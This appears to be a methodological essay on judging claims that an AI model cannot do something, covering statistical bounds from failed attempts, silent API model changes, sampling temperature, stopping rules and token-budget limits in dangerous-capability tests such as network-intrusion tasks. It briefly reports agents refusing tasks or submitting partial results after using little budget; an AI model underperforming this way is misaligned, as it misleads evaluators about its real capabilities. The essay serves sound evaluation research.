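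Chance events need more care in a test of inability than in an ecologist's experiment. Hurlbert considers an event harmless if it affects every unit in every treatment, since it cannot create a difference between treatments. But such an event can be misleading when the test only records failures. If the login page of the practice network is broken, all 1,000 attempts will fail, and the log will look like strong evidence of inability. The evaluator can guard against this by having a person complete the task in the same environment.

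Each trial also has to be a new run of the model, starting without information from earlier trials. Lin advises researchers to avoid chat websites for repeated testing, because features such as memory and custom instructions can carry information from one session to the next. Lin also warns that some research software stores a model's reply and returns it when the same prompt is repeated. An evaluator using such software could record fifty failures from a single attempt.

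### One patient, many periods

Medical researchers can study a single patient with an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient alternates between a drug and a comparison, such as a placebo, over several periods in random order. According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (Leal De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), Hogben and Sim presented the idea to physicians in 1953, but it had no effective champion until Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University took it up about thirty years later. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials.

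In a trial on a single patient, the sample size is the number of periods or measurements. Counting these is not pseudoreplication, because the researcher randomizes the periods and draws a conclusion only about that patient. Lazic and colleagues accept a sequence of observations on one subject as an experimental unit for this kind of design.

Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, advise using N-of-1 trials primarily to make decisions about an individual's care. A trial might justify paying for an expensive drug for the patient who took part. To estimate the average effect in a population, researchers need a series of trials on different patients. *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* likewise holds that individual trials cannot be generalized unless researchers combine several. Similarly, an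 evaluator cannot generalize from one checkpoint to its training recipe without testing other models trained with that recipe.

Most difficulties in an N-of-1 trial come from the patient's body. The drug has to work within one period and wear off before the next, so researchers insert washout periods without treatment or ignore the first measurements after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that ignoring them requires untestable assumptions about how long the drug's effect lasts. The patient may also get better for unrelated reasons, and each measurement tends to resemble the one before, which rules out standard methods such as the t-test. The design therefore works best for chronic conditions that are fairly stable. *Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia* recommends it for choosing between antipsychotic drugs.

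A checkpoint has none of these problems if the evaluator resets it properly. It needs no washout, because nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The evaluator can also give scaffold A to one copy and scaffold B to another at the same time, so that a slow network would affect both. Even a permanent treatment such as retraining is possible, because the evaluator can retrain a copy and still go back to the original.

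However, N-of-1 trials are designed to compare treatments. If 500 attempts with scaffold A and 500 with scaffold B all fail, the evaluator has found no difference between the scaffolds and still knows little about what the checkpoint could do with a third. N-of-1 trials show that one subject can be enough for a valid experiment, but they offer no method for interpreting a long run of failures, whereas software engineers have developed one.

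### One program, many inputs

Engineers who test the software in an aircraft or a nuclear plant have one fixed program and want to show that a certain event almost never happens. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain that software does not wear out and its faults are present from the start, so chance enters through the sequence of inputs from the outside world. If every input is equally likely to cause an error, the chance of a clean run follows the formula behind the zero-success bound. An error in the program corresponds to a success by the model, since each is the event the tester fears, so an hour without errors corresponds to a batch of failed attempts.

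An engineer who wants to certify one autopilot needs many inputs that resemble those of real flights, not twenty different autopilots. Identical copies of the program can share the testing. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with a single copy, but 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an aircraft system. Copies of an AI model are far cheaper, and its success rate can be worrying at levels well above one in a billion, which take fewer trials to detect.

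Extra copies of an ordinary program help only if they receive different inputs. Ten thousand copies of an autopilot would all respond the same way to the same input. Repeating a task with a language model can produce a different response, but the evaluator still needs a good range of tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how to turn a failure-free test into a forecast. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the engineer began with no opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

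*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for the next 1,000. An engineer with no other evidence would have to test the program for a billion hours to reach an even chance of a billion trouble-free hours.

The evaluator's 1,000 failures look less reassuring under the same formula. With attempts in place of hours, the model has an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 similar attempts. If users make a million such attempts after release, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1%. At a success rate of 0.3%, the evaluator's upper bound for the 20 tested tasks, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes.

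This forecast may be too pessimistic, because it depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. The calculation spreads that belief over all positive failure rates and gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. An inability claim, taken literally, means that the model's success rate is zero. An evaluator with good independent reasons for believing this can be more confident than the formula allows, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe in those odds before she starts testing.

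A development method's good record gives less assurance about its next product than engineers might hope. If all *n* of a method's products have met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again for someone with no prior opinion. Even if an evaluator knew for certain that one checkpoint lacked a capability, the formula would give only a two in three chance that another run of the same recipe would lack it.

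The most serious limitation is the choice of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. AI evaluators have a harder version of this problem because some users will search for inputs that bring out the capability. A combination of weather readings that would crash an autopilot comes up only by chance, but a criminal who wants to break into a network will keep changing the prompt.

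Engineers still use probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it at the most demanding safety level, while recognizing that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The method works well for modest targets, such as showing that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at a well-defined range of tasks. Showing that no user will ever succeed is a much more demanding target.

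Any change to the program undermines the record. Engineers usually repair a fault when they find it, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure. An update to an AI model raises the same difficulty, and the evaluator may not know about the update.

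### Is it still the same model?

Hurlbert accepts that researchers can save a lot of work by assuming that some source of confusion is absent. But he defines a controlled experiment as one whose conclusions do not depend on such assumptions being true. For AI models, researchers need to check the assumption that the tested system stayed the same.

An evaluator who has the model's weights can keep a copy of them. Most outside evaluators send requests to a provider's API, a connection through which one program uses another, and see only the model's name. The provider may change the weights, software or hardware without changing that name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that some providers might quietly use a compressed version of the model to save money, or switch to a smaller one at busy times. The failures an evaluator records could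 then come from a weaker model than the one named in the report.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compares averages over several requests. In laboratory tests on five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

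The team then monitored 189 API endpoints, each offering a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. It found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long test would have about a one in six chance of spanning a change. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and a detected change may not affect any dangerous capability. It also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the replies.

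The weights can also stay the same while the system around them changes. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues report that the company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. An evaluator testing Grok on those days would have unknowingly used the wrong scaffold.

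### Different answers at temperature zero

Some variation remains at temperature zero, even when nobody changes anything, because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it added from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs so many additions that their order can slightly change its scores for the next token.

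Providers process requests from many users in batches. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and identified this as the main cause of variation at temperature zero. A model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using it at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the variation generally grew when the model ran on four graphics processors instead of two, and that storing numbers with more digits largely removed it.

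At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so a rounding difference changes its choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. But one different token can change everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how it can lead an AI agent to a different search query, tool call or code edit in *The Token Not Taken*. Rounding differences also shift token probabilities, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these shifts may affect performance at higher temperatures too.

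Engineers can eliminate this variation if they accept somewhat slower runs, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem. Exact reproducibility helps explain why a particular attempt went wrong. An inability claim does not require it, because the claim is about how often the model succeeds, and small random fluctuations around a stable average don't change that. A lasting shift in the average is a bigger problem for the claim.

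### When the computer is the obstacle

An agent can also fail because its computer is too slow or runs out of memory. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on tasks they carry out on a computer's command line. To choose limits on time, memory and processing power that would not affect the final scores, it first ran the tasks with far more of each than usual. Agents then had fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

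Most of the remaining errors were refusals or attempts that exceeded the token limit. Neither is good evidence of inability, because the model either did not try the task or was cut off before finishing. If a task needs more memory than the test computer has, every attempt will fail for the same reason, and resetting the model will not help. The evaluator should therefore record why each attempt ended and separate crashes, timeouts and refusals from attempts that the model finished but got wrong.

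### What to freeze and what to record

Before reporting that "the same model" failed 1,000 times, an evaluator has to account for everything that could have changed between attempts. An evaluator who holds the weights should record a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file is altered. They should also record the number format, hardware and software used to run the model. The record should cover the scaffold too, including the system prompt, the list of tools and the rules for retrying after an error, along with the temperature, the budget and the limits on time and memory.

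The environment is harder to keep constant than the model. Hydari and Iqbal observe that fixing the random seed cannot keep a webpage from changing, and they suggest using snapshots of the environment or replaying recorded tool responses. Replay is limited for capability tests because a recording has no response to an action that nobody tried before. A fresh copy of a practice network is better, since the model can explore it freely and the evaluator can restore it after every attempt.

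For a model behind an API, Lin recommends choosing an exact version instead of a general name, and keeping the date, the full prompts and the raw outputs. The evaluator should also check for silent changes during the test. Chauvin and colleagues count two APIs as equivalent if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. An evaluator can't test every prompt but can send a few fixed ones before, during and after the attempts and see whether the average response shifts. If it shifts after attempt 600, the attempts tested two systems. The zero-success bound for the 20 tasks is then 0.5% for the old system and 0.7% for the new one, and only the last 400 failures are direct evidence about the system users can now reach.

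## What do cheap attempts and the temperature setting do to independence?

Even if the checks leave the evaluator confident that all 1,000 failed attempts used the same checkpoint, scaffold and budget, the zero-success bound also requires the attempts to be independent. If fifty attempts target the same practice network, and its only weakness is of a kind this model never notices, all fifty will fail. This shared cause of failure makes the attempts dependent if the claim is about networks of that kind, but not if it is only about that one network.

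### Chance within a task and between tasks

Each task *i* has a success probability *p*ᵢ, the share of attempts that would succeed over endless attempts with the same checkpoint, prompt and sampling settings. Each attempt is then like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability *p*ᵢ. If the evaluator resets the model and the environment every time, the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, so the attempts at that task are independent.

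The attempts look correlated to someone who draws a new task and does not know its *p*ᵢ. After ten failures, this person will suspect that the task is hard and expect the eleventh attempt to fail too. The attempts have not influenced one another, but they all depend on the same unknown *p*ᵢ. The fifty attempts are therefore independent evidence about one task but correlated evidence about tasks of that kind.

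A short calculation gives the size of the correlation. Let μ be the average of *p* over all the tasks the evaluator could have drawn. One attempt at a randomly drawn task succeeds with probability μ, and because its score is 0 or 1, the score has a variance of μ(1 − μ). That variance has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)].

Var(*p*) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the variance of attempts at a single task, averaged over the tasks. The two sides agree because the average of *p*² is Var(*p*) + μ².

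Now let the evaluator draw *m* tasks at random, make *k* attempts at each and average all the scores. Averaging *k* attempts divides the variance within a task by *k*, but it doesn't change how hard the task is. Averaging over *m* tasks divides both parts by *m*. The variance of the overall average is

Var(*p*)/*m* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*mk*).

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited attempts, Var(*p*)/*m* would remain, because the evaluator would still have seen only *m* tasks. In this model the intraclass correlation is ρ = Var(*p*)/(μ(1 − μ)), and substituting it into the formula gives μ(1 − μ)/(*mk*) multiplied by the design effect.

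*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(*p*) is then 1/12 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Making two attempts at each task instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four attempts cut it by half and six by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts should spread them over as many tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using 400 attempts when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks. The standard error is 68% lower with four attempts at each of 100 tasks than with forty attempts at each of ten.

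Tasks can resemble one another too. Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one of them, DROP. If an engineer built the 20 practice networks from five templates, the evaluator may have a sample of only five for claims about other networks.

### Twenty tasks with fifty failures each

When a log contains no successes, we need exact probabilities instead of variances. In the two-level model, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is the product of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^50 over the 20 tasks.

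The average success rate on these 20 tasks is at most 0.3%. This bound holds even though the tasks differ in difficulty and the original derivation assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success. Write *p̄* for the average of the 20 rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the product of the 20 factors (1 − *p*ᵢ) is at most (1 − *p̄*)^20. The chance that every attempt fails is then at most (1 − *p̄*)^1000, its value if every task had the rate *p̄*. If *p̄* were above 0.3%, that chance would be below 5%.

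For example, suppose the model succeeds 6% of the time on one task and never on the other 19. Its average success rate is 0.3%, and the chance of recording no successes is 4.5%. If all 20 tasks had a success rate of 0.3%, that chance would be slightly higher, at 5.0%. Differences in difficulty between tasks only make the bound more cautious than it needs to be.

If the model fails all fifty tries at each of the 20 tasks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on every task is at most 5.8%. The bound covers all the tasks at once because the model must fail even the easiest one fifty times, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its success rate on that task were above 5.8%. With twenty separate statements at 95% confidence, the evaluator would normally expect about one to be wrong, but that does not apply here.

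Unequal difficulty does not affect the 13.9% bound on the share of new tasks the model would solve within fifty attempts, because each task counts only once toward that bound.

The evaluator could instead have made one attempt at each of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks. If every attempt failed, the same reasoning would give the bounds in the right-hand column.

| Quantity | 20 tasks, 50 attempts each | 1,000 tasks, 1 attempt each |
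|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on the tested tasks | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Success rate on any one tested task | 5.8% | 95% |
| Average success rate on new tasks | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Share of new tasks solved within 50 attempts | 13.9% | 13.9% |

For claims about new tasks, 1,000 tasks are at least as good as 20 in every respect. The 13.9% in the third row of the middle column allows for the worst case, in which the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Repeats give better information only about a particular task, which matters if the evaluator fears one specific attack. But they are much cheaper, because a repeat costs only the computing, while somebody has to build and check every new practice network.

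### What the temperature setting changes

Before choosing a token, a language model scores every candidate. The software divides each score by the temperature and makes the candidate's probability proportional to *e* raised to the result. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At 0.2 it picks that one 99.3% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the higher-scoring candidate approaches 100%.

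If the evaluator sets the temperature to zero and removes rounding differences and every other source of chance, the model does the same thing on every attempt at a task. Each *p*ᵢ is then either 0 or 1, so one attempt is enough to determine it and the other 49 add no information. If the model fails all 20 tasks, its success rate on those tasks at this setting is exactly zero, and the evaluator needs no bound. For new tasks, the bound is still 13.9% because the evaluator still has 20 observations.

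A census at temperature zero can be badly misleading about what the model can do. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success depends on temperature for four small open models, on questions in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the model either always succeeded at zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse.

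Many questions that a model failed at temperature zero were easy for it at a temperature only slightly higher. Orly and colleagues suggest that a little randomness was enough to stop the model from giving a wrong answer it would otherwise always give. An evaluator who repeated such a question 1,000 times at temperature zero would record 1,000 failures on a task that the model can often do.

According to *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026), a higher temperature helps if the successful answers have lower scores than the model's answers on average, because it shifts probability towards unlikely answers. It hurts if the successful answers are among the most likely. If an evaluator suspects that a model can break into a network only by an unusual route, a low temperature is a poor choice.

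Raising the temperature from zero also lowers the correlation between attempts, so an experimenter might raise it to make attempts more independent. Miller warns against the opposite change, lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, in a section titled "Don't touch the thermostat!" For example, on a test of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variation between attempts at the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises from one third to 1.

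The average score can change as well. In Miller's other example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, and lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. The rounding helps here because the model is more likely to be right than wrong on most questions. Rounding lowers the score when success is less likely than failure. If a model would choose the only useful first command 30% of the time and a useless one 70% of the time, it will always choose the useless one at temperature zero.

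The temperature setting therefore changes the *p*ᵢ as well as how alike the attempts are. Plots of land and patients have no such setting. An ecologist cannot adjust eight leaf bags at one spot to behave less alike, and if she could, she would no longer be measuring how leaves rot in that lake. Fifty attempts at temperature 1 give more information than fifty at temperature zero, but about a different quantity.

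Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, offer a rule for such cases. If the reported result names the level of a setting, each level defines a separate quantity, and the researcher should report it separately. If the result does not name the level and any level could stand in for any other, the researcher can average over the levels. By this rule, "The model failed at temperature 0.7" is a complete claim, but "The model failed" is about some range of temperatures, and one setting isn't a sample of that range.

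### Choosing a temperature for a test of inability

For a single task, the best temperature does not depend on how many attempts the evaluator makes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) and Jeong both explain that the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, rises with *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The temperature with the highest *p* is therefore best for every *k*.

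For a set of tasks, the best temperature can depend on the number of attempts per task. In one of Jeong's examples, half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30*t* at temperature *t*, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.25 + 0.15*t*. The model solves the most tasks at temperature zero with one or two attempts per task, at 0.54 with five, and at 0.67 with ten. With more attempts, the model will probably solve the easy tasks anyway, so the result depends more on the hard ones. Jeong cites a similar pattern in Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, whose best temperature was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Jeong also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls as attempts increase, so the evaluator has to check which way it moves for the tasks being tested.

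A developer's default temperature usually has to suit people who want a good answer the first time. An evaluator who makes fifty attempts at a hard task and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds may need a higher temperature.

Spreading the attempts over several temperatures is a reasonable hedge for an evaluator, who cannot tune the temperature on a task the model has never solved. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for their questions, and it beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. A single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts recovered most of that gain. An even spread did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature, but never much worse, because some attempts always fell in a useful range.

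Splitting the attempts across several temperatures loosens some of the upper bounds on the success rate. If the evaluator makes ten attempts at a task at each of five temperatures and all fail, the upper bound is 5.8% for the success rate averaged over the five temperatures, but 25.9% for the rate at the best of them.

Temperature does not always matter this much. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Randomness presumably does little to help a model recall a fact it never learned. But these are averages, so some questions may have gone from failure to success while others went the other way. A single task that goes from failure to success matters more than the average when the claim is that a model cannot do something.

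### How alike repeated attempts are in practice

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for AI agents, mostly by running them 64 times on each question. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tool use, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. Under the design-effect formula, the GAIA range means that fifty attempts at one question are worth between 1.3 and 3.1 independent attempts as evidence about questions of that kind, and the evaluator's 1,000 attempts are worth between 26 and 63.

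The team treats a low ρ as a warning, because a single run then gives a poor idea of which questions an agent can answer. Someone looking for rare successes could instead treat it as a reason to try again, since an inconsistent agent may succeed on another attempt. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly, and about 70% of the variation in its scores was between repeated attempts at the same question. This measurement is the closest to the evaluator's situation and the one where repeats were most useful. Part of the variation may have come from slow servers, though, because the team counted any attempt that ran over 120 seconds as a wrong answer.

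*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examines the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks. Over more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that variation between attempts was usually larger than variation between tasks, and concluded that repeating tasks can make an experiment much more precise. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. An inability claim is about one model, so that variation remains.

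Wang's data on individual models agree better with those of Mustahsan and colleagues. If a model's average score is μ, its success rates on different tasks roughly follow a Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution, so most are near 0 or 1. This distribution has variance μ(1 − μ)/2, which makes ρ one half. Wang adds that the fit would improve if the distribution gave some tasks a success rate of exactly zero, since there are questions that every model fails.

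Wang also found that temperature mainly changes how much of the variation is between tasks and how much is between attempts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, more of the variation was between tasks at a temperature of 0.2, and the reverse was true at 0.8. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

A model's average score can vary very little across repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks and still be a poor predictor of its score on other tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering design tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for its average score was only 0.305 to 0.326. That interval doesn't account for the choice of tasks, so another 26 tasks could give a score well outside it.

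An evaluator who uses a value of ρ from published work also needs to check what the groups were. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same formula to separate noise between runs from real differences, but it groups the runs by agent configuration within one task. Its values measure how well a single run distinguishes configurations, so an evaluator can't use them to judge how much repeated attempts reveal about other tasks.

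### Why a clean log cannot reveal ρ

If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can't estimate ρ and has to assume a value. The assumed value strongly affects the bound on the average success rate for new tasks. The table shows three ways success rates might vary between tasks. For each, it gives the average success rate at which 20 tasks with 50 attempts each would have a 5% chance of producing no successes.

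| How success rates vary between tasks | ρ | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same rate | 0 | 0.3% |
| Rates follow Wang's Beta distribution | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| The model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest | 1 | 13.9% |

The same log is equally likely in all three cases, so it gives no evidence for one over another. Lower average rates don't help either, because a clean log becomes almost certain as the rate approaches zero, whatever ρ is. The middle figure is less than half the 7.4% that the design-effect approximation gave for the same ρ, so the shape of the distribution matters too. Wang's distribution comes from ordinary benchmarks on which models often succeed, and nobody can tell from a clean log whether it applies to a task that a model has never solved.

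The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing claims that do not require knowing ρ. The 0.3% bound on the average over the tested tasks, the 5.8% bound on any one of them and the 13.9% bound on the share of new tasks all hold for every value of ρ.

### Users can try again too

Being able to make many attempts easily helps people who want the capability as much as it helps the evaluator. At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The zero-success bound is defined by this same calculation, so a run of *n* failures can never rule out a success rate that would be enough for a user who makes *n* attempts.

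To give useful assurance, the evaluator needs many more attempts than the user. Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that someone who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of any success. The success rate then has to be below about 0.005%, and showing this takes about 58,400 failures in a row. At any scale, the evaluator needs about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the user might make.

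How much a user gains from repeated attempts depends on how success rates vary across tasks. Wang compares a model that has a 10% chance on every task with one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but after fifty attempts at each task, the first will have solved 99.5% of them and the second still only half. When ρ is low, repeated attempts give an evaluator more information and also help an attacker solve more tasks.

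The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. An attacker can tell when a program has broken into a network, and so can run 1,000 attempts and ignore the failures. But a flawed laboratory protocol may look as convincing as a sound one, and someone with 1,000 protocols, three of them correct, may have no practical way to find the three. The chance of at least one success therefore matters more when successes are easy to recognize, and the rate per attempt matters more when they are not.

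### When to stop trying

Evaluations usually fix the number of attempts in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an alternative, optstop, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, released in August 2026. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model's starting assumptions. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a target, such as five percentage points, or when further attempts have stopped narrowing it. In nine trial settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, with little effect on the scores.

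Such a rule is risky when a model almost never succeeds, because a run of failures soon produces a narrow interval close to zero. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the purpose of a test may be to find a single rare success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. An interval that would normally have to be narrower than five percentage points must then be narrower than one. The fallback rule also becomes five times as strict about whether the interval has stopped narrowing.

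Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data from 200 tasks with ten attempts each and a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 of the 2,000 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 attempts and estimated the rate at 0.8%. The nine trial settings did not test the safeguard, since their lowest score was about 5%.

However, the simulation switched the safeguard on when the estimate was below 10%, but the released version does so below 1% by default. With an early estimate of 2.7%, the released version might have stopped before the safeguard switched on. An evaluator who expects very few successes should consider raising the threshold.

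Optstop is also poorly suited to showing that a rate is close to zero, because its statistical model starts from the assumption that success rates centre on 50% and never lets the rate for any task fall below 0.25%. In simulations with a true rate of zero, its intervals never contained zero. At a success rate of 0.25%, a user needs only about 1,200 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, so many worrying rates lie below that floor. Pilditch also lists "epoch pseudoreplication" (an epoch is one round of attempts at every task) as a limitation of the tests. Correlation between repeated attempts affects how soon optstop stops.

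The zero-success bound remains valid if testing stops early. If every attempt fails, a fixed stopping rule can take effect at only one point, so the evaluator can calculate the bound from the number of attempts made. Stopping early does loosen the bound, which is 2.5% after 120 failures and 0.3% after 910.

Simpler stopping rules can do more harm. One common rule, described in *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for AISI's testing software Inspect, skips the remaining attempts at a task once the model has consistently got it right or wrong. This saves money when the aim is an average score, but in a test of inability, a model stopped after five failures at a task could still have a success rate of up to 45% on it. A stopping rule also sets only the number of attempts, and AISI has found that a fixed budget can make agents look less capable than they are.

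## How does the tester's effort change the result?

An agent that reaches its token limit halfway through a task scores zero, the same as an agent that finishes the task and gets it wrong. But only the finished run shows where the agent's approach led. An evaluator who repeats the test 1,000 times under the same limit may just be stopping the model at the same point each time.

### Failures that end too soon

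Medical researchers face this problem in survival studies. If a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived for more than five years. They call such an observation censored and do not infer from it that the patient will never die.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the same idea to language models that answer mathematics questions. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1 several times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens. In a third, the model was testing small primes one by one and had reached 43 when it hit the limit. With more tokens it might have reached 97. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats AI agents similarly, and records the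 number of steps an agent needed to succeed or the number its budget allowed, whichever is smaller.

Let *F*(*B*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds within *B* tokens, and *U*(*B*) the chance that it is still unfinished at that point. An attempt that would succeed without any limit either succeeds within *B* tokens or is still running when the limit stops it. Therefore

*F*(∞) ≤ *F*(*B*) + *U*(*B*).

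The zero-success bound applies only to *F*(*B*), the success rate within the limit. Suppose 600 of the evaluator's 1,000 attempts hit the limit, and in the other 400 the agent gave up or submitted a wrong answer. The success rate on the 20 tasks within the limit is then at most 0.3%. But these results are also compatible with a model that would succeed in about 60% of attempts if the evaluator let it continue. If a million attempts also produced no successes and the same share hit the limit, the bound would fall to 0.0003%, but the possible success rate without the limit would still be about 60%.

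The 60% is a worst case, and the agent may have been far from success when it ran out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. When the testers simulated a range of token budgets, substantially larger ones barely raised the model's success rate, possibly because it was using its tokens unproductively.

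Rerunning the interrupted attempts is a more direct check. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, and the limit stopped 21 runs. When all 21 were repeated without the limit, some agents did substantially better, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do when asked directly. Another agent handed in partial results after using only about 1% of its tokens, so its failure is poor evidence of inability.

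### What larger budgets revealed

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how recent models performed as testers raised the models' compute budgets. The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. The results form a capability curve, which plots a model's score against its budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

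In each of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. About 8% of these tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI would have recorded all of those successes as failures under the 2.5 million token limit it had used in earlier work.

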